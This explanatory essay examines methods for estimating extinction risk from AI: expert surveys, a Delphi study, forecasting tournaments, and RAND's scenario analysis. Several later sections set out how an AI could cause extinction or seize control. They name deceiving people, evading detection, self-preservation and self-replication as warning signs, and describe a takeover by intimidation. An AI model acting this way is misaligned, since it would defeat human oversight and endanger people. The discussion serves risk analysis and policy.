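When only 10% or 15% of people respond to a survey, the missing answers could in principle move the median almost anywhere. Critics have long suspected that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply. AI Impacts has a good answer to this. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people left when they came to the alarming ones.

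This evidence is weaker against the opposite suspicion, that researchers who dislike such surveys refuse to take part. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers have seen the most advanced systems, but they also have careers and money at stake.

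A self-selected sample can give a very different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but the researchers attribute it partly to the kind of people who attended.

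Survey results also depend on whether respondents are asked for a number. A survey from University College London used open-ended questions, and Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts the survey's headline figure with the probabilities that AI Impacts obtained. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance when asked for a probability may still mention misinformation or job losses first in an open-ended answer. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of AI causing extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others considered it low, and a third group, which a median would leave out, thought that too little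 was known to give an estimate.

It is also unclear what the respondents are experts in. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. This doesn't mean their estimates are too low or too high. People who study AI safety know the arguments better, but many chose the subject because they already found the arguments convincing.

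### A Delphi study of AI risks

Beard and colleagues had recommended AI as a prime subject for structured methods because the existing surveys were so unstructured. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave ratings and reasons over three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm by late 2030, first assuming that organisations would take no additional measures against AI risks and then assuming that they would take pragmatic ones.

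Without new measures, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. With new measures, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so the threshold is far below extinction and below most definitions of a global catastrophe. The scale also put authoritarian rule over the whole world on the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.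 The study gives a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around its highest figure, but this reflects how precisely it measured the panel's average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is.

The figures are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count as both a misuse of AI and a dangerous capability. If every other catastrophe were also a case of dangerous capabilities, the total would equal the 21.5% estimated for that risk. The experts judged each risk separately, so it is unclear where in this range they would put the total.

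### Why medians do not combine

A similar problem arises when an analyst multiplies survey results to get the probability of a chain of events. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that people will build superintelligent AI and the chance that it will cause extinction if they do.

| | AI is built | Extinction, if it is built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
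| Third expert | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 25%, but the median of the experts' own totals is 9%. The figures differ because the people in this group who think the first step likely think the second unlikely, and taking each median separately hides that connection. Means have the same problem. The mean for each step is 50%, which again gives 25%, while the mean of the totals is about 14%.

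An organiser can avoid this by asking each expert about every step and multiplying each expert's own answers together before combining the results. The choice between the median and the mean still matters. If you adopted the view of one of the three experts at random, your overall probability of extinction would be the mean, 14%. The median is less sensitive to a few wild answers, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. In AI Impacts' latest survey the mean is nearly twice the median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the survey's combined forecasts of dates also depend on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to merge the curves.

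### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policymakers should ignore surveys of this kind. They know of only three ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic, and they think none of them works for forecasts of extinction from AI.

A forecaster can reason from similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents, and choosing a different set of accidents might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The thousandfold spread across Freitas-Groff's reference classes supports their point.

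Alternatively, the forecaster can deduce the probability from a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how impact frequency falls as energy rises. Data from nuclear tests also help to show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for how technology and government will develop.

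The last option is to offer a subjective probability and point to a good record on other questions. But a talent for predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and long-term forecasts take too long to check. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. It would take roughly a hundred million or a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring formula, to tell with confidence which forecaster is better.

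This last argument is weaker than it seems, because an organiser could ask only about rare events. If someone gave 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none of them happened, the forecasts would look doubtful, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A few hundred questions could therefore identify a person who habitually gives one-in-a-million risks a 1% chance. They would not show whether the same person exaggerates the risk from AI, so it is still doubtful whether skill carries over.

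Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high.

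Their case was also stronger in 2024, when there was less evidence that could change anyone's mind. Incidents since then, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are some evidence of how well developers control their systems, but they still do not show how often to expect a catastrophe.

Grace's main reply, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, is that governments cannot avoid guessing. A decision to regulate a technology or to leave it alone already depends on some view of the dangers, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose that a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. On expected cost alone, the measure is worth taking if the probability *p* of the catastrophe satisfies

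*p* × 0.5 × $100 trillion > $1 billion,

which means any *p* above 1 in 50,000. A minister who rejects the measure on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, and critics can reasonably ask why.

The reply shows that we can't avoid using some probability, but not that a survey is a good source for one. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates and would rather they prompted more careful analysis than have governments act on the exact numbers. It also claims a more modest use for the surveys. They showed that people were wrong when they said nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

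Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The calculation above suggests that governments could choose from a somewhat wider range. With a threshold of 1 in 50,000, experts who put the risk at 1% and experts who put it at 25% should both support the measure, so their disagreement does not matter. If the measure cost $2.5 trillion, the threshold would be 5%, and only the second group should support it. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations can lower the threshold until almost any cost seems justified, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's argument for believing in God. When a measure is expensive, they think, a government has the greatest need to explain its figures to the people who will bear the cost, and a survey median does not provide that explanation.

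## Forecasting research: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Nobody could reward the AI researchers in these surveys for accuracy, because the right answers are unknown. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking about events a few months or a couple of years away and scoring each forecast once the outcome is known. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, funded a large tournament with questions such as whether a ruler would fall or how much a commodity would cost. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgement Project. According to *Research Summary*, the project's best method gave a probability on the correct side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions.

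The forecasters with the best records became known as superforecasters. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, cite growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. In 2022, Tetlock and others asked superforecasters and experts about human extinction by 2100, which is much further ahead than any question in the superforecasters' records.

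### How a tournament scores forecasts

Many tournaments use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add the errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles all these figures.)

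Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming to be certain it will happen would give a worse expected score of 0.30.

This incentive disappears when the question is about extinction. Like a prediction market, a tournament can pay out only if humanity survives, and forecasters would have to wait until 2100 for the prize. If humanity does survive, a forecast of 6% scores 0.0036, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score of 0. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore say zero whatever they believed.

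### Rewarding people for predicting one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a substitute that can produce a score within days. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. If the other team's median for extinction is 2%, someone who predicted 3% earns more than someone who predicted 10%.

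The hope is that people who cannot coordinate will converge on the correct answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers would win if all three chose it. But suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group does. If they also expect serious modelling to lead everyone to the same number, their best strategy is to do it too.

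The weakness is that people win by answering 500 million because serious modelling produces that number, whether or not it is right. If all the models leave out the same danger, all three people win the prize with a wrong answer. Someone who notices the omission has a reason to keep quiet about it, because the others probably haven't noticed.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, a team of 50 has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it. This would work for an untranslated news article that anyone who found it would recognise as important, but less well for an unpopular argument that most of the team has already heard and rejected. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call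 such measures a "silver standard", to complement the gold standard of real outcomes.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 members of the public, who answered ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. The researchers told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, a second that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that a random draw would decide the winners. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which took account of each person's full range of forecasts, the group predicting the panel's forecasts did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes.

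This shows that asking people to predict good forecasters' answers can motivate them as well as asking them to predict what will happen. But the superforecasters had years of practice on questions like next month's oil price and none on extinction, so the experiment cannot show whether predicting a panel's view of extinction brings people any closer to the truth.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the organisers, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and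 revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. The organisers also experimented with bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted others' forecasts well.

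The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. They come from the interview, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the discussion below that announcement. Karger and Tetlock help to run the institute. For AI and nuclear war, the experts' column includes only forecasts by specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
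|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| The same, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The two groups agreed almost exactly on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Their estimates equal about 1 in 2 million a year, well below the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 that follows from humanity's long survival. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that experts don't give higher numbers for everything, and that the groups agree when they have a historical record to work from. They may also have agreed because they had read the same estimates.

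The superforecasters and the experts disagreed most about AI. They differed far more about its consequences than about when it would arrive. Superforecasters expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2060, and experts expected it by 2046. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. In the debates, people who worried less about AI were more confident that regulation would limit dangerous systems, that progress would slow, and that developers would learn to give AI human values.

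Estimates differed even in how they ranked the risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 30 times that from nuclear war. Ord's figures were not for extinction alone, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Relative risks are supposed to be easier to judge than absolute ones, yet these two estimates of relative risk differed by a factor of about 200.

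The choice of participants probably affected these medians. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long been concerned with existential risk. There were only about ten nuclear experts, so replacing a few of them could have changed their median considerably. Karger says that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were too small, and that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. Both absences would make the groups look more alike than they are.

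The institute also reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates for every risk. Under reciprocal scoring, this counts in favour of the lower estimates. But the same pattern could arise if people tend to assume that others think as they do, because those with unusually high estimates would then predict the median badly, whether or not they were right about the risk.

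### Why debate changed so little

Most forecasts changed little over the four months. The clearest exception was extinction from AI, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger hesitates to attribute even this change to persuasion, because news about AI at the time may have changed people's minds by itself.

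Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that forecasters looked for evidence to confirm their existing views because they had little risk of an embarrassing score on questions about the distant future. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

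They also say that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if the evidence was weak, because Bayesians would then stay close to their priors. The participants' failure to agree therefore doesn't suggest bias, although their overconfidence about other people's views suggests some.

Several participants blamed the format in comments on the institute's announcement. They debated in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. Many participants dropped out, including 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters, according to one commenter. Some exchanges were also poor. Karger remembers an expert relying on Ord's book and a superforecaster replying that it was merely one philosopher's opinion.

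The Forecasting Research Institute later tested this explanation in a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger says the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, yet hardly converged. Poor conversation therefore cannot be the main reason for the disagreement.

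The group then searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them in *Conditional Trees*, in which experts draw simplified Bayesian networks leading from near-term events to the long-term risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed rating each question by the gap between people's forecasts after a "yes" and after a "no", divided by the typical spread of forecasts after each answer. If people would put the risk at 20% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no", with a typical spread of 5 points in both cases, the question rates 3. A question with no bearing on the risk, such as whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, rates close to zero.

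Even the best crux was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. They also held similar views about the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction and the loss of half the population along with a large drop in well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Timing matters for how urgent the problem is, but the sceptics also saw a serious long-term risk from AI.

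### The short-term results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

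Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
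| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on every row, by factors of about two to four. If the four results were independent, multiplying the factors would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four could have the same explanation, that AI improved faster than expected, so the evidence is much weaker than that. On climate technology, by contrast, both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, and the experts' forecasts were further off.

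Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This reflects less badly on them than it might seem to, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Neither rule is much help with existential risk, because assuming no change always predicts survival and there is no trend in extinctions to extend.

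The most important result for this field is that participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-term estimates of any risk. Trusting the better forecasters would not settle the dispute, because they were on both sides. With only 38 questions, the tournament could have missed a modest correlation. Karger had expected an unclear result anyway, because people who disagreed strongly about AI risk had made similar short-term forecasts, so the outcomes could do little to show which side was right. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom thinks that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

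### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 5%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. The organisers then gave the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and asked them to answer again by filling in the number in "1 in X". The median dropped to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

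The first of these is 750,000 times lower than the original answer. The answer format and the list of examples had both changed, so we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed. People usually see percentages used for everyday uncertainties and odds used for things like lotteries, so the format alone might matter. In a later survey, Karger's team removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. This suggests that the examples matter, and that some people were using the bottom of whatever scale they saw to mean "very unlikely". An organiser could separate the effects by randomly assigning people to four versions of the question, using percentages or odds, with and without examples.

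Both answers look unreliable. Karger illustrates the problem with percentages using the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. The very low answers imply a confidence that is hard to justify. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear war by 2100 at 10%, and the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million, must believe that fewer than one in 1.5 million nuclear wars would kill everyone.

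Examples can also improve a forecast. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and Karger told her that the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. This was only one person answering one question, but researchers could test different formats in a similar way, using rare events with known frequencies. Karger described early results from such an experiment in 2024, in which some formats produced more accurate answers than others, but he cautioned that the results might not hold up. In its 2025 review of the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

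Nobody tried the second format on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. A reduction by a factor of only a thousand would lower the superforecasters' estimate from 1% to 1 in 100,000.

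A change of that size would reverse decisions. The billion-dollar safety measure discussed under expert surveys was worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 50,000, so the original 1% would justify it but 1 in 100,000 would not. Karger advises running the calculation with both groups' estimates and trusting the conclusion only if it stays the same. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers, and found that the answer depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

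### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute began surveying the same people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes these surveys, which ask experts, superforecasters and the public what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports second-round answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy institute staff. Early results in the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed of change.

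The panel will run for three years, so its organisers can check some forecasts and see how people revise the others. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, which repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. Returning to the same panel is an advantage over one-off surveys of AI researchers, which cannot show whether people changed their minds or different people replied.

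Forecasts of people's opinions are easily mistaken for forecasts of events, as an early error by the institute shows. The institute gave the panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. But a panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

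## Policy analysis: RAND's test of AI extinction scenarios

The forecasters in the persuasion tournament disagreed about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In May 2025 RAND, the organisation behind the Delphi technique, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether AI could cause extinction at all. Their hypothesis, Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out, and they set out to disprove the hypothesis.

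Human extinction requires more than a collapse of civilisation. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

The RAND team took three hazards that people often call existential, nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and worked out what an AI would need to do to kill everyone with each. The probability that AI deliberately causes extinction is the probability that it tries multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries, and the team studied only the second of these.

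### Three scenarios

RAND's exercise was a scenario analysis, in which researchers describe a possible future in detail and examine what it would require. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls it a wargame and quotes the main conclusions of RAND's report.

| Hazard | Conclusion | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Survives |
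| Pathogens | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out | Survives, because the threat is not conclusive |
| Malicious geoengineering (deliberately heating the planet) | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would be instrumental | Possibly refuted |

Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would have to kill nearly all of these survivors, including those in communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but deliberate heating on a far larger scale might make even those uninhabitable.

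The researchers concluded that none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They argue that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The list can therefore serve as a set of warning signs, though some are easier to observe than others. A government can find out which factories an AI system controls, but an AI that is good at deception may hide its objective. Vermeer points out that developers have already observed a capacity for deception in their systems. A later RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), adds self-preservation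 and the ability to replicate without human help to the warning signs.

The first item on the list, intent to cause extinction, is the most doubtful. Humans drove many large animals to extinction without intending to, and an AI pursuing some other goal might likewise destroy what people need to live. RAND's finding that extinction requires intent applies to the three scenarios its researchers examined, mostly one at a time. They acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

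### What the test can show

The hypothesis is that no workable scenario exists, so one sound scenario would refute it, but no number of failed attempts would prove it. Failed attempts are still evidence for it, and a better search provides stronger evidence. Suppose you start with a 50% probability that a workable scenario exists. If the researchers had a 90% chance of finding one that existed, their failure should lower that probability to about 9%. If they had only a 30% chance, it should fall only to about 41%. A search by three people through three hazards is probably closer to the second case, especially when the imagined adversary is more inventive than they are.

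The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario with a 30% chance of killing everyone would not be conclusive, so it would not refute the hypothesis, but no government would find that reassuring. Similarly, the finding on pathogens establishes neither that AI is an extinction threat nor that humanity would survive. By choosing this hypothesis, the team put the burden of proof on people who see a danger.

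The geoengineering result is harder to classify. RAND's researchers called it a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but they could not say what AI would contribute. If people could do the same thing without AI, the scenario shows that humanity is vulnerable but not that AI is the threat. But if this scenario doesn't count as a falsification, it is hard to imagine one that would, since nobody can demonstrate an extinction in advance.

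Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. This is a fair summary of the three scenarios, but not an estimate of probability. A task that looks immensely difficult to researchers might be much easier for the kind of system they were imagining.

### Extinction after a loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the study should have started with how an AI might take control. Conquerors usually take a territory by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, without killing everyone there. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam had killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI might take control in a similar way, perhaps using propaganda and hired workers. It could then cause extinction by any means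 and over any length of time, and a comment below the post suggests that it would have billions of years.

Without a deadline, several of the obstacles RAND identified become much smaller. An AI that already ruled would have less need to hide, and people could keep maintaining its power stations until machines could replace them. The AI would still need a reason to kill people. The Dutch example mainly supports the claim that an invader can take control with relatively few deaths. Most of the population survived the occupation, but the occupiers used their control to murder most of the country's Jews.

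A commenter objected that the Observatory was changing the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only methods of extinction, and asked for a concrete counterexample. The objection is only partly right, because RAND's hypothesis covers every scenario that anyone can describe, including one in which the AI takes over first. But the Observatory does not explain in any detail how an AI would gain control, and it concedes that its account is speculative and that calculation would do little to settle the matter. Its reply shows a large gap in RAND's search but does not provide a conclusive scenario that would refute the hypothesis.

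The dispute matters less for existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of human control even if nobody dies. RAND's findings therefore have little bearing on an estimate like Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises leading to humanity's loss of power.

### Unstated assumptions

Much of the argument about AI and extinction depends on unstated conditions. To look for these conditions, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and analysed 81 papers for their review, *AI going rogue?* At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

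They found almost none of the papers discussed what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. Most described AI as an independent agent whose abilities kept growing. Many defined it by comparison with humans, and a considerable share relied on ideas such as consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire them.

The reviewers also criticise the widespread use of probabilities, which they think makes speculation seem precise and authors seem like experts on the future. The papers they cite reach very different conclusions. Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that progress in AI agents based on language models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%.

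Bareis and colleagues' checklist for readers of such papers includes how the author assumes AI's abilities will grow (steadily, exponentially or only under certain conditions), whether the argument accounts for ownership, infrastructure and regulation, and whether the author stands to gain from drawing attention to AI. RAND's study does fairly well on infrastructure, because two of its four requirements concern physical systems and maintenance. It does less well on growth, because it assumes a very capable AI without explaining how anyone would build it.

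Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Their review does not establish this, because they examined how well authors supported their claims, not whether the missing conditions are likely to hold. A paper that never mentions electricity leaves out an assumption, but it may still be right about what AI will do once companies have built the power stations.

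Filling in the conditions at least gives people something to check. Thorstad, one of the exceptions in the review, argued that physical limits on chips and declining research productivity would slow AI's growth. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence against an early slowdown, though not against an eventual one. The review acknowledges that its two databases leave out much of the debate, including many critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

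### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution because he thinks this makes sense only if people care little about the benefits. But someone who values the benefits highly could still favour a halt if the risk were large enough, and RAND's study did not estimate the risk. His other recommendations are easier to defend. Reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety would be useful even if AI could never cause extinction.

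Governments need a way to find such measures, because experts are unlikely to agree soon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Hinton called any such figure a wild guess.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes methods for choosing policies under deep uncertainty, when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its outcomes are or how to value them. Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best policy for it. With these methods, they look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well across many plausible futures.

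*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes one of these methods, Robust Decision Making, as running the analysis backward. The people involved first agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Finally, they compare ways of preventing those failures, and repeat the process if necessary.

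In 2007 RAND used this method to help a water agency in Southern California that had written a 25-year plan without considering climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than expected. Nearly all the high costs came from a combination of three conditions: less rain, less water soaking into the ground and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. If the agency reviewed the plan every five years and corrected any growing shortage, the number of high-cost cases fell to about 30. With two further improvements it fell to 25. The agency adopted this version with the support of some customers who doubted that the climate was changing.

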